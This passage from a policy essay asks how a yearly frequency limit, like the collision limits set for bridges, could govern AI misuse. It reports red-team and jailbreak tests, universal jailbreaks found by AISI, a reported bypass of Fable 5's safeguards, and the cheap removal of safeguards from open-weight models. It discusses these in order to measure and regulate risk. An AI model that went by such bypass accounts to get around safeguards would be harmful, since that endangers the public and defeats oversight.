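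For most of these tests, the researchers calculated the chance of one specific harmful answer, which takes less work than generating and grading thousands of answers. In a smaller, more realistic test that generated repeated answers, they correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the worst request would work more than half the time.

Errors of this size might be acceptable, since the two ways of calculating the AF of the LA-1 Bridge differ by a factor of about 2,500. The more serious limitation is that Jones and colleagues took the test requests and the "deployment" requests from the same source, another AI model that did not adapt to refusals. The method predicts what happens when more people make the same kinds of attempts, but it doesn't cover new kinds of attempts.

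*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports reliable forecasts for unseen requests using a related method, but under easier conditions. The researchers made 7,725 requests by paraphrasing 309 originals, then used 30% of them to predict results for the other 70%, a group only about 2.3 times as large.

### Turning effort into a yearly risk

Testers can measure how long it takes to get past a safeguard instead of how often it fails. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) uses this measure to estimate a yearly risk. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The paper's safety case is for a hypothetical developer whose assistant could help novices cause large-scale harm. It defines novices as people with little relevant experience and less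 than $30,000.

Experts first write a representative set of harmful requests. The developer then pays a red team, people who attack a system to test it, to get the AI to answer these requests, and records how many answers each member gets and how much time the member spent. Red-team members keep their accounts when they do something that would normally get them banned, but the developer adds to their recorded time the time a real user would need to get a new account. The result is a curve that shows how much delay the safeguards add.

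The developer combines this curve with expert estimates of how many people try each year, how long they persist, and how their chance of success grows with time. The model multiplies the expected number of successes a year by the damage from each, but a frequency target requires only the expected number of successes.

The table shows an invented case with 20 attempts a year, in which the safeguards double the time people need to make the same progress with the assistant.

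| Time a person will spend | People a year | Chance of success without the assistant | With the assistant, no safeguards | With the assistant and safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 10 | 0 | 0.1% | 0 |
| 90 days | 8 | 0.2% | 1% | 0.3% |
| 180 days | 2 | 1% | 4% | 1% |
| Expected successes a year | | 0.036 | 0.170 | 0.044 |

Without safeguards, the assistant adds 0.134 successes a year, or about one every seven and a half years. With safeguards, it adds 0.008 a year, or one every 125 years. The safeguards reduce the rate without blocking anyone completely, because most people give up before getting past them.

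AISI, which took part in the work, describes this link between test results and risk models as the work's key contribution. The link gives AI developers a common unit, as bridge engineers already have for force and strength. A developer can compare the hours attackers will spend with the hours they would need to get past the safeguards.

The estimate still depends on the number of people who try, and it assumes that attempts are independent. Clymer and colleagues call their model a toy with highly uncertain inputs. They write that some of its assumptions are false, but that developers can choose inputs that err on the side of caution.

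They model shared bypasses in a separate simulation, in which the safeguards suddenly stop working for everyone. With their example inputs, the risk takes three months to cross the developer's limit, because novices still need time to finish their projects. A developer who strengthens the safeguards or restricts access within one month would therefore act in time.

This part of the argument is weaker. The simulation assumes that the bypass does not lead more people to try, although news of a working bypass gives them an obvious reason to do so. It also assumes that harm takes a long time to prepare. If a bypass let someone cause large-scale harm within a few days, a month would be too slow. Clymer and colleagues leave threats that develop this quickly as an open problem.

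### Measured results

Anthropic's tests of its "constitutional classifiers", filters that screen requests and answers, show how much the unit of measurement matters. In early 2025, Anthropic reported that the filters cut the success rate of 10,000 automatically generated attacks from 86% to 4.4%. In tests of an earlier, stricter version, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets a whole set of forbidden questions answered.

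Anthropic then opened the newer filters to the public for a week in February 2025. The 339 participants held more than 300,000 chats over about 3,700 hours. Four participants got through all eight levels of the challenge, one with a universal jailbreak.

The 300,000 chats produced four successes, but they were not independent attempts, because each participant held hundreds and learned from them. The rate of one success in 75,000 chats therefore can't be compared directly with a target of one in 100,000 attempts, although the two are close. The test also produced one success per 85 participants (95% interval about 0.3% to 3%), or one per 925 hours of effort.

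Nobody in the first group succeeded, but that is weaker evidence than 3,000 hours might suggest. By the rule of three, no successes among 183 people only puts the success rate below about 1.6% per person. The public test's rate of 1.2% is below that limit, so the two results would be compatible even if the filters had been equally strong.

Clymer and colleagues cite joint American and British government tests from 2024 as evidence that models were then highly vulnerable to jailbreaks. In December 2025 AISI reported that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, but that some systems had become much harder to jailbreak. Its experts needed about ten minutes to jailbreak one model for biological misuse, and more than seven hours for another released six months later. That is a large improvement if every attacker has to do this work, but if one expert publishes the method,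 others need only the time it takes to find and copy it, until the developer fixes the vulnerability.

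## What AI companies and laws use in place of a frequency

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have policies on severe misuse, but none sets a limit on its annual frequency. The European, Californian and New York rules on advanced AI don't set one either. The companies rely mainly on capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that trigger set precautions. A risk threshold would instead limit how likely and how severe the harm may be. AASHTO's limits on AF are risk thresholds. They set the severity at one collapsed bridge and the maximum likelihood at 0.0001 or 0.001 a year.

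### The company frameworks

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the safety policies of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. No company expressed the risk it would accept as a combination of severity and probability. None scored above 10% for setting a measurable limit on how often its safeguards may fail, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%. The median total score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. The team worked at SaferAI and based its criteria on an earlier proposal that one member had helped write, so a low score partly reflects a difference between the company's approach to risk and SaferAI's, but the absence of a stated probability doesn't depend on the scoring.

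The three leading companies have since revised their policies without adding a frequency. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on July 8 has two thresholds for weapons. A model reaches the first if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. It reaches the second if a well-funded team could use it to develop a new weapon with consequences like those of COVID-19 or worse, without recruiting one of the world's few hundred leading specialists. The policy has no threshold for hacking. According to Anterola and colleagues, a 2025 version listed hacking but left the threshold undefined, and Anthropic dropped the category in February 2026.

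OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, covers hacking. Its second tier is for models that remove the bottlenecks keeping small organizations from scaling up their attacks. The third is for models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. For biological and chemical weapons, the second tier starts when a model gives novices meaningfully more help with known threats than the tools of 2021 did. Anthropic's threshold for new weapons suggests a different baseline, the best AI models of 2023.

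Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers weapons, hacking and harmful manipulation. It defines a critical capability level as the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm. The company's September 2025 wording for hacking, which Anterola and colleagues quote, comes closest to a risk threshold because it refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm is the probability of harm multiplied by its amount, but the wording gives neither.

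All three policies describe likelihood in words. Anthropic recommends that developers show users will not become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe. OpenAI estimates the probability of harm from weapons and hacking, and deploys a model only if the remaining risk is within "acceptable levels". Google DeepMind also requires an acceptable level of risk and judges it partly by how often related events have happened in the past, but its framework sets no limit on that frequency.

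Anthropic has gone furthest in promising estimates. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report, which must analyze the risk that remains after safeguards. Anthropic's (2026) history of its Responsible Scaling Policy describes these reports as quantifying the risk of all its deployed models. But the policy sets no limit to compare any estimate with, and leaves the chief executive and another officer to decide whether the benefits justify the risk. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* welcomes the reports for making the company more transparent, but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

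The policies also change often. Anthropic has issued nine versions since September 2023, while AASHTO's two limits have stayed the same since 1991. Frequent revision makes sense when the technology is changing this fast, but it becomes hard to tell whether a company is accepting more risk than it did a year earlier.

### Comparing with competitors

The three companies also take their competitors' models into account. Google DeepMind, for example, considers a release unlikely to add much risk if other public models are about as capable and have few safeguards. This makes some sense, because withholding a model prevents little harm if criminals can download an equally capable one.

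The danger, as Ziosi and colleagues explain, is that the total risk can rise without anyone noticing, because each company compares its model with a baseline that keeps moving. Suppose that every release may add 10% to the existing frequency of misuse failures. After ten releases the frequency is

1.1¹⁰ = 2.6

times what it was at the start, although each company kept to the rule. An AF limit doesn't work this way. A bridge owner can't meet it by pointing to a weaker bridge upstream.

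As a partial check, Anthropic requires its Risk Reports to state significant risks in absolute terms, even where its own contribution is small. If a comparison with competitors plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the trust that oversees the company must approve the report.

### One threshold, three frequencies

In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Critical is the top level in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an older policy that remains in use, and its wording for hacking matches the third tier of the newer policy. OpenAI treats a model as having crossed a threshold when it can't rule this out, which is a cautious way to handle doubts about a model's abilities. But how often someone will use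 those abilities to cause a disaster also depends on who has access, how many of them try and how well the safeguards work.

The table uses invented numbers to show how much this matters. It counts attempts to cause an incident with more than $1 billion in damage, and the model is the same in every case.

| Release condition | Attempts a year | Share that get past the safeguards | Chance that one then succeeds | Incidents a year |
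|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted customers | 2 | 1% | 1% | 0.0002 (one in 5,000 years) |
| Public access | 40 | 5% | 1% | 0.02 (one in 50 years) |
| Downloadable weights | 40 | 100% | 1% | 0.4 (one in 2.5 years) |

The model is over the capability threshold in every row, yet the frequency in the last row is 2,000 times that in the first. A company whose model crosses the threshold must strengthen its safeguards, which lowers the frequency. But without a stated limit, nobody outside the company can judge whether the frequency is low enough. One developer might allow an incident every 50 years and another only one every 5,000 years, and both could call the remaining risk acceptable.

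Leaving out likelihood can also make a threshold too strict. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) point out in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that companies have mostly asked whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm, not how likely that harm is. If the people who want to cause the harm can't access the model, or if society has improved its defenses, a company may be restricting a useful model for little benefit.

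### Severity without frequency in law

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. They could base the thresholds on model capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or other factors, as long as it was possible to assess whether a model had breached them. A company could therefore keep the promise without estimating a probability. At the same summit, 27 countries and the European Union announced that they also intended to define such thresholds, according to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025).

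Under the EU's AI Act, measures against the most serious risks of general-purpose models should reflect both severity and probability. Companies can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, which comes closest to requiring a number. According to Ziosi and colleagues, a company must decide which risks to accept using criteria that include a safety margin. The margin allows for models improving after testing, tests missing some of what a model can do, and people getting around safeguards. A company may state its risk estimate as a range of probabilities with a range of damage in euros, but it may also write "unlikely" beside "high" impact, or use a single word such as "moderate". Ziosi and colleagues add that companies often leave out the safety margin.

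The AI Act does set one firm number: it presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. Computation is easy to measure but only loosely related to harm, so Koessler and colleagues recommend using such a threshold to pick out models for closer study, not to decide whether they are safe.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set a severity threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, but no frequency. OpenAI's governance framework, written partly to comply with the California law, covers "foreseeable and material" risks of such an event. A material risk must have some minimum likelihood, but one reader could take that to be one in 100 a year and another one in a million.

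Even the threshold for severe harm varies between documents. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets it at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. That dollar figure is at least a hundred times the one in the two state laws. xAI's policy, as quoted by Stelling and colleagues, uses more than 100 deaths or $1 billion. A promise of no more than one such event in 1,000 years would therefore mean very different things from different companies.

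According to Stelling and colleagues, California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own published framework, though it is unclear what would count as a violation. It is hard to prove that a company broke a promise to keep risk acceptable, but a promise of no more than one incident in 1,000 years would give the state something definite to check. The law therefore gives developers a reason not to write down a number. Owners of old bridges had a similar reason not to calculate an AF.

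### The case for a number

A company that releases a powerful model accepts some chance of harm, even if it never states how much. Koessler and colleagues argue that it should choose the acceptable level before estimating the risk of a particular model. Once the model is finished and competitors are about to release theirs, the company has a strong incentive to decide that whatever risk it finds is acceptable.

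A number also allows comparisons. If a company measures the risks from hacking and from biological weapons in the same unit, such as expected deaths a year, it can spend its safety budget where it prevents the most harm. Capability thresholds set separately for each field may unintentionally allow a much higher risk in one than in another. If a company changes its limit from one incident in 1,000 years to one in 100, outsiders can also see that it has become less strict.

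Finally, a limit on harm leaves developers free to choose how to meet it. A rule that required today's filters might be useless against next year's attacks. Bridge owners already have this freedom, and they use the AF to check whether the measures they choose are good enough.

### The case against

The main objection to risk thresholds is that nobody can estimate the risks reliably. Koessler and colleagues accept this, though they favor thresholds. There are few past incidents, the events that matter most are rare, and researchers don't understand well why AI systems fail. Raman and colleagues note that estimates for rare or new catastrophes tend to span a very broad range. If a developer's estimate runs from one incident in 20 years to one in 20,000, the developer can't use a limit of one in 1,000 to decide whether to release the model.

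A single figure can also hide this uncertainty. Ziosi and colleagues warn of false precision, especially when people use scores to compare very different risks. Some harms, such as discrimination, are hard to express as a probability and an amount, and a company that manages by numbers may neglect them.

Then there is gaming. A developer that wants to release a model has every reason to produce a low estimate, and it doesn't need to lie to get one. If it multiplies five uncertain factors and chooses a value for each that is 30% too low, the result is

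0.7⁵ = 0.17

or about a sixth of the true figure. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate experts about each stage of an attack, so that none of them controls the total. This makes it harder to steer the result, but doesn't help if all the experts are too optimistic.

People also disagree about values, such as how to weigh a scientific advance against a small chance of mass death. This is a weaker objection, because companies already make that choice whenever they release a model, and a public number would only make that choice visible.

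Experience with bridges suggests that manipulated estimates would be a bigger obstacle to a limit on AI misuse than unreliable ones. The two ways of calculating the LA-1 Bridge's AF give very different results, but the limit still helps designers because they all use the same method. AASHTO prescribes the base rate, the bell curve and the formula for collapse, so an owner who wants a low AF can adjust only a few inputs. An AI developer would choose nearly all the inputs, so a limit on AI misuse would be of little use without a standard method of calculation.

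### A number that informs the decision

Koessler and colleagues recommend combining a risk threshold with a capability threshold. A company or regulator first defines the risk threshold, then models how people might use an AI system to cause harm and works out the level of ability at which the risk would exceed that threshold. That level becomes the capability threshold, which the company mainly relies on because tests of ability are much more certain than estimates of harm.

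The invented figures for public access show how this could work. Suppose that a regulator allows one incident in 100 years, or 0.01 a year. With 40 attempts a year, of which 5% get past the safeguards, the highest acceptable chance of success is

0.01 / (40 × 0.05) = 0.005

or one in 200. The model in the table, at one in 100, is too capable for those safeguards. Its developer could halve the share of attempts that get through, or restrict access. If the regulator also wanted a tenfold safety margin, the capability threshold would be one in 2,000.

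Testers could check such a threshold. By the rule of three, they would need about 600 attempts without a success to show that the chance is below one in 200, and about 6,000 for one in 2,000. At $168 an attempt, the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on AISI's hardest network, the first test would cost about $100,000 and the second about $1 million. It would be harder to show that success on a test network predicts success in the real world.

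Bridge designers use their limit in a similar way when they choose a design vessel, but the bridge limit is binding. Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds for AI to inform decisions without determining them, at least until the estimates improve. A company that exceeded a risk threshold might have to notify its board or a regulator, or pay for more tests by outsiders. It could also leave a capability threshold unchanged if the model had large benefits or there was good reason to doubt the risk estimate.

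This is sensible given the quality of the estimates, but it brings back much of the discretion that a number was supposed to remove. A company could exceed its limit every year and find a good reason each time. Requiring it to publish the estimate, the limit and its reason for going ahead would at least let others see the pattern. Raman and colleagues are stricter, and argue for thresholds that are "good, not perfect", with margins wide enough to err on the side of safety.

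### Numbers proposed so far

Few people have proposed a figure. Koessler and colleagues suggest wording that limits the increase, in percentage points, in the chance that criminals use a system to cause a certain amount of damage, but they leave both numbers blank. Raman and colleagues give guidance on setting thresholds but do not set any. Anterola and colleagues use a figure of $1 billion a year, but it limits the expected harm from cybercrime, not the frequency of an event.

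Borrowing a limit from another industry doesn't settle what the limit for AI should be, because a regulator could find a precedent for almost any number. Many regulators limit an individual's risk of death to one in a million a year, but for accidents that kill 1,000 people, a survey cited by Koessler and colleagues found that the acceptable frequency ranges from once in a million years to once in 100 billion years. British rules for transporting dangerous substances are at the lax end, and Swiss rules for fixed installations and tunnels are at the strict end.

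The alternative is to weigh harms against benefits, which few regulators have done systematically. Shipping regulators are an exception. They took the ratio of benefits to deaths in aviation, measuring benefits by company revenue, and applied it to ships. This would work badly for AI because much of the value of a scientific discovery never appears in the revenue of the company whose model made it.

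Whoever picks a number also has to decide what it covers. American regulators once had three limits for rocket launches, 30 in a million each for debris, toxic gas and blast. They replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million, which permits about the same total. A limit for AI could apply to a model, a company or the whole industry. If ten companies are each allowed one incident in 1,000 years, the public should expect one a century. A yearly limit also needs a rule for slow harms, since someone might take several years to develop a biological weapon with a model's help.

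### Who could set the number and check it

Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate choice to set a risk threshold, because the public bears the harm. In aviation, the government, not the manufacturer, sets how often a catastrophic failure is allowed to happen. In its policy, Anthropic also favors having third parties decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. A professional body could write the first version of a threshold, as AASHTO did for bridges, but AASHTO's limits became compulsory only once a federal regulation adopted them.

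The next opportunity in the United States is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed with President Trump in September 2026. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

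Internal controls generally concern procedures, such as who must approve a release and what records the company keeps. A company could follow them fully and still release a model that people often misuse, just as the Key Bridge passed its inspections but collapsed when a ship hit it. Standards for these controls could still help prepare for a frequency target if they required companies to record the misuse attempts they detect, the results of safeguard tests and the estimates behind each release.

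Outside evaluators have begun to work inside AI companies. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which let OpenAI redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

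Evaluators with this kind of access are well placed to check how many attempts a company detects and how many get past its safeguards, but less able to check the rest of the calculation. Koessler and colleagues point out that companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have the intelligence about attackers and about society's weak points. Checking a whole frequency estimate would take both kinds of knowledge, so a government body such as AISI is a stronger candidate than a private auditor working alone.

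Auditors' independence is another problem. Ziosi and colleagues describe research on earlier audits in which the developer chose and paid the assessor, defined the scope and could sometimes block unfavorable findings. Proposed remedies include pooled funding, a list of auditors that a regulator assigns in rotation, and a legal right to publish critical findings. Anthropic's policy excludes reviewers with a financial interest in the company, but Anthropic still selects the reviewers, with the approval of its trust. The policy requires a full outside review only when a report both covers a model that can largely automate AI research and omits important information. A model that had crossed only the weapons thresholds would not trigger a full review unless the trust asked for one.

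### The dispute over enforcement

Someone must also have the power to act when a company exceeds the limit. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined legislation in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The legislation would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the laboratories and let the government block risky training. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

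Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry's established companies shape its rules to their own advantage. The charge deserves to be taken seriously because Anthropic could afford the assessments more easily than a new competitor and already has evaluators in its offices. Ziosi and colleagues also note that only a handful of well-resourced organizations can carry out rigorous evaluations, so the people who write the method and those who apply it might come from the same small group. But the plan would also slow Anthropic down, and a rule can be useful even if the company proposing it stands to gain.

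A limit on harm could answer part of the objection, because a small developer whose model gives criminals little help would meet it without expensive safeguards. A simple test of the model's ability could exempt such developers from the full calculation. A published limit would also restrain the regulator in its dealings with the largest companies. An official who can block a training run whenever the risk seems too high has a great deal of discretion, and a company could challenge that decision much more easily if the law set a maximum risk.

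## AI models already released when a rule arrives

American rules exempt bridges built before the vessel-collision code from the AF limit for as long as they stand. AI laws also exempt some older systems, but the terms vary, and several exemptions end on a fixed date.

### What the EU's AI Act exempts

The Act's duties for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, took effect on August 2, 2025, according to *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. Developers whose models were on the market before then have until August 2, 2027 to comply, whereas owners of old bridges never faced such a deadline.

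High-risk AI systems have a different exemption. These systems include some that identify people by biometric traits, and safety components of certain regulated products. If such a system is on the market before the duties for high-risk systems begin, the Act applies to it only if its design changes significantly after that date. Like a bridge owner, a private company can therefore stay exempt indefinitely if it doesn't significantly change the system's design.

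| Already on the market | Cut-off date | When the duties apply |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | August 2, 2027 |
| Systems that generate text, images, audio or video (duty to mark the output) | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2026 |
| High-risk systems for listed sensitive uses | December 2, 2027 | only after a significant design change |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | August 2, 2028 | only after a significant design change |
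| High-risk systems intended for public authorities | as in the two rows above | August 2, 2030 at the latest |

The original cut-off for high-risk systems was August 2, 2026 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 111*). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it by 16 months for sensitive uses and 24 months for products, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It left the terms for older general-purpose models unchanged.

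The exemption is also wider than the one for bridges. According to the amendment's preamble, a company that lawfully sold one unit of a high-risk system before the cut-off can keep selling others of the same design without new duties. Under an equivalent rule for bridges, a state that finished one bridge in 1990 could still be building copies of it today. The duties the company avoids include protecting the system against attacks by outsiders, the requirement that matters most for misuse.

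No exemption covers the practices that the Act bans outright. Since December 2, 2026, these have included supplying a system that lacks reasonable safeguards and can foreseeably generate sexual images of real people without their consent.

How the transitional terms apply to modified versions of general-purpose models is less clear. The article of the Act that sets those terms doesn't mention later modifications. Simmons & Simmons' *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act*, a law firm's analysis, treats a modified version as covered if it, too, was on the market before August 2, 2025.

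### How California treats older models

California's *SB 53* (2025) requires a transparency report when a developer releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk. A model released before the law needs no report unless its developer substantially modifies it.

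Other duties cover old and new models alike. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them. A large developer's safety framework must cover all its frontier models, and the developer must review it every year. But the law doesn't require the developer to retest released models, so a yearly review could leave an old risk assessment unchanged.

Large developers also decide for themselves what counts as a substantial modification. The law only makes them describe in their frameworks how they decide.

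Later training by the developer counts toward the computing threshold. If a company trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and then adds 2 × 10²⁵ of fine-tuning, the total of 1.1 × 10²⁶ makes it a frontier model. If someone else downloads a frontier model's weights and retrains it with little computing power to stop refusing requests, that person doesn't appear to become a frontier developer, because the definition depends on how much computing power they used. Perhaps nobody would have to report on the retrained version.

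### Changing or withdrawing a hosted model

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can add a safeguard for every user at once, or switch the model off. Anthropic did both in June 2026.

On June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this use of export controls unprecedented. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

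Anthropic understood the reason for the order to be a reported way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic (2026), the technique gave access only to routine defensive security work. The company still trained a new classifier to block it, and when the classifier stops a request, an older model answers instead. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* reports that the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and both models returned on July 1, 19 days after the order.

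Cody (2026) argues in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* that the order was hard to sustain while similar capabilities were available elsewhere. That may have played a part, but the government lifted the order only after Anthropic had agreed to more safeguards, which explains the decision at least as well.

Closing a bypass in 19 days is very fast compared with installing dolphins, which takes bridge owners years and tens of millions of dollars. The speed matters for a frequency target because a bypass that causes two misuse failures a day would cause 38 in 19 days and 1,460 if left open for two years.

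Honest users bear much of the burden. They all lost access to both models in June, although the order concerned only foreign nationals. If Anthropic had already had a way to verify nationality, it could have cut off fewer people. Filters are also a continuing burden. Fable 5 passes requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to another model, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research and drug development for now.

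The same methods work for models that only employees or vetted customers can use, and withdrawing one disrupts fewer people. A developer that knows its customers can also warn them directly or restrict one account instead of every account.

### Weights that people have downloaded

A developer can't change or switch off copies of a model on other people's computers. It can publish a safer version and stop distributing the old one, but nobody has to upgrade, and criminals have good reason to keep using the old version.

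In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The report is political. Republicans chair both committees, the two chairmen wrote the foreword, and in the title of its press release, *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), the House Select Committee on China accuses China of trying to get American companies "addicted" to its models. But the report's account of how copies spread applies to open-weight models from any country. A company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without saying where it came from.

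Airbnb uses customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models for customer support. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) cites the House committees' figure of roughly 80,000 interactions a day for one assistant, and reports that neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had a commercial agreement with a Chinese developer. If Alibaba found a dangerous flaw in Qwen, it would have no contract requiring Airbnb to install a fix, and it might not know which other companies to warn.

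It isn't clear how long replacement would take. Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reported a warning that removing the models would take several years and cost taxpayers billions. In the foreword, those figures refer to removing equipment made by the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE from American networks, for which Congress funded a $5 billion program. For AI models, the chairmen write that replacement can take months of work. Even at months per product, replacing the models across a whole economy could still take years, because someone would have to find the copies first.

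Even a complete replacement program for businesses would do little to reduce misuse, because criminals would keep their copies. The committees report that removing the safeguards from a powerful open-weight model costs a few thousand dollars in computing. They also cite an American developer's finding, from September, that the newest model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, which had been too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The developer presumably competes with Zhipu, but the US standards agency, NIST, also found Zhipu's model to be the most capable open-weight model at hacking so far.

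The committees recommend building an American alternative. An American open-weight model would reduce dependence on China, but it would be just as hard to recall.

European lawmakers have made some allowance for this problem. Their new ban on systems that generate sexual images without consent requires a provider to respond when people get around its safeguards. The preamble says that what counts as a reasonable response depends on how the provider released the system, for example as open source.

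### How an unchanged model leaves its design envelope

The Key Bridge became more dangerous as ships grew, although its piers stayed the same. A model can also become more dangerous without any change to its weights if new tools or attack methods appear after its release. A risk assessment made at release covers only the tools and methods that the testers knew about.

In late September and early October 2026, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. According to public reports that the House committees cite, the attacker used an open-source tool for testing network security, powered by a DeepSeek model. The tool lets the model do things it can't do alone, such as run commands on a network. The case doesn't show how much the tool added, but testers who had tried the model only as a chatbot could have missed this use.

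A model can also become more dangerous as attackers learn from one another and as better methods of fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples) make its safeguards easier to remove or teach it new skills.

These changes multiply. Suppose that people make 40 serious attempts a year to cause a certain kind of disaster with a model. Of these, 5% get past the safeguards, and 0.1% of those succeed:

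40 × 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.002

or one disaster in 500 years. Two years later, three times as many people try, twice the share get past the safeguards, and new tools make success five times as likely:

120 × 0.10 × 0.005 = 0.06

or one in about 17 years. The numbers are invented, but three fairly modest changes have raised the frequency by a factor of 30.

If an attacker connects a downloaded copy of a model to a powerful new tool, neither the European rule for high-risk systems nor California's transparency report requirement would require a new assessment. Both depend on a change to the system or model itself, and the attacker hasn't changed the provider's product. A provider that makes the same connection in its own product may have changed the design.

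### What could trigger a new assessment

A rule could instead require a new assessment when the conditions around a model change. The table compares four possible triggers.

| Trigger | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| A set time has passed | easy to check, and the developer can act on the result | easy to check, but existing copies stay the same |
| Someone connects a new kind of tool | the developer knows its own tools and can see many of its customers' | mostly invisible |
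| Use jumps | visible in the developer's logs | download counts are a poor guide |
| Someone reports a bypass | the developer can reproduce it and block it | adds little if people can already remove the safeguards |

A fixed schedule is the simplest trigger and the only one that doesn't rely on anyone noticing a change. A yearly schedule is probably too slow for hacking, because an open-weight model took only five months to match Mythos Preview. Anthropic's interval of three to six months for its Risk Reports seems more suitable for the most capable models.

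New tools need a narrower trigger, because assessing every calendar or spreadsheet connection would waste time. The rule could name the kinds of tools that greatly increase what a model can do, such as those that run code on outside networks or move money.

A developer can use its last estimate to calculate how much growth in use should trigger a reassessment. If the share of users who attempt misuse and their chance of success stay the same, the frequency of failures rises in proportion to use. If a model has an estimated 0.002 failures a year and a limit of 0.01, its use could grow fivefold before it reached the limit. Since the estimate is uncertain, it would be safer to reassess after use has doubled. This doesn't work for open weights, because download counts don't measure use, and a single download may serve 80,000 conversations a day or none.

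The Fable 5 case shows why a bypass should trigger an assessment rather than automatic withdrawal. Anthropic objected that the government's standard would essentially halt all new releases if applied across the industry. The company had an obvious interest in objecting, but AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, so a rule that withdrew every model with a known bypass could leave none available. The developer should first have to test what the bypass lets people do, then withdraw the model if the risk is too high and a fix will take too long. The rule should also cover privately reported bypasses, since a developer may hear of one before the public does.

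For an open-weight model, the more useful trigger is a new way to make the model more capable, such as a much better fine-tuning method or attack tool. The developer couldn't fix existing copies, but the results could lead cloud companies to restrict the model on their servers and likely victims to strengthen their defenses. They could also help the developer decide whether to release the next model's weights.

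The assessment before release therefore matters much more for open-weight models. Testers should remove the safeguards themselves, connect the model to the best available tools, and leave a margin for improvements over the years that people are likely to use it.

### The cost to small developers and open research

Four hacking tests a year, with 600 attempts each, would cost about $400,000 at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost per run. That is less than 0.1% of revenue for a company at California's $500 million threshold, but it could exceed the whole budget of a university project or a young company.

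Lawmakers have mostly dealt with this by exempting small organizations or simplifying their duties. The EU's 2026 amendment extends a simplified form of quality management from the smallest firms to all small and medium-sized ones. California's legislature wrote in its law's findings that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but it also acknowledged there that these companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risks in the future. A short, cheap test of dangerous abilities would be a better filter than revenue, because a small developer could skip the full assessment if its model scored low on the test.

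A research group may publish a model at the end of a grant, just before its members move to other jobs. If publishing obliged groups to reassess a model for as long as anyone used it, many would keep their weights private. Other scientists would then lose fixed copies for repeating experiments, and safety researchers would lose models whose inner workings they can study directly.

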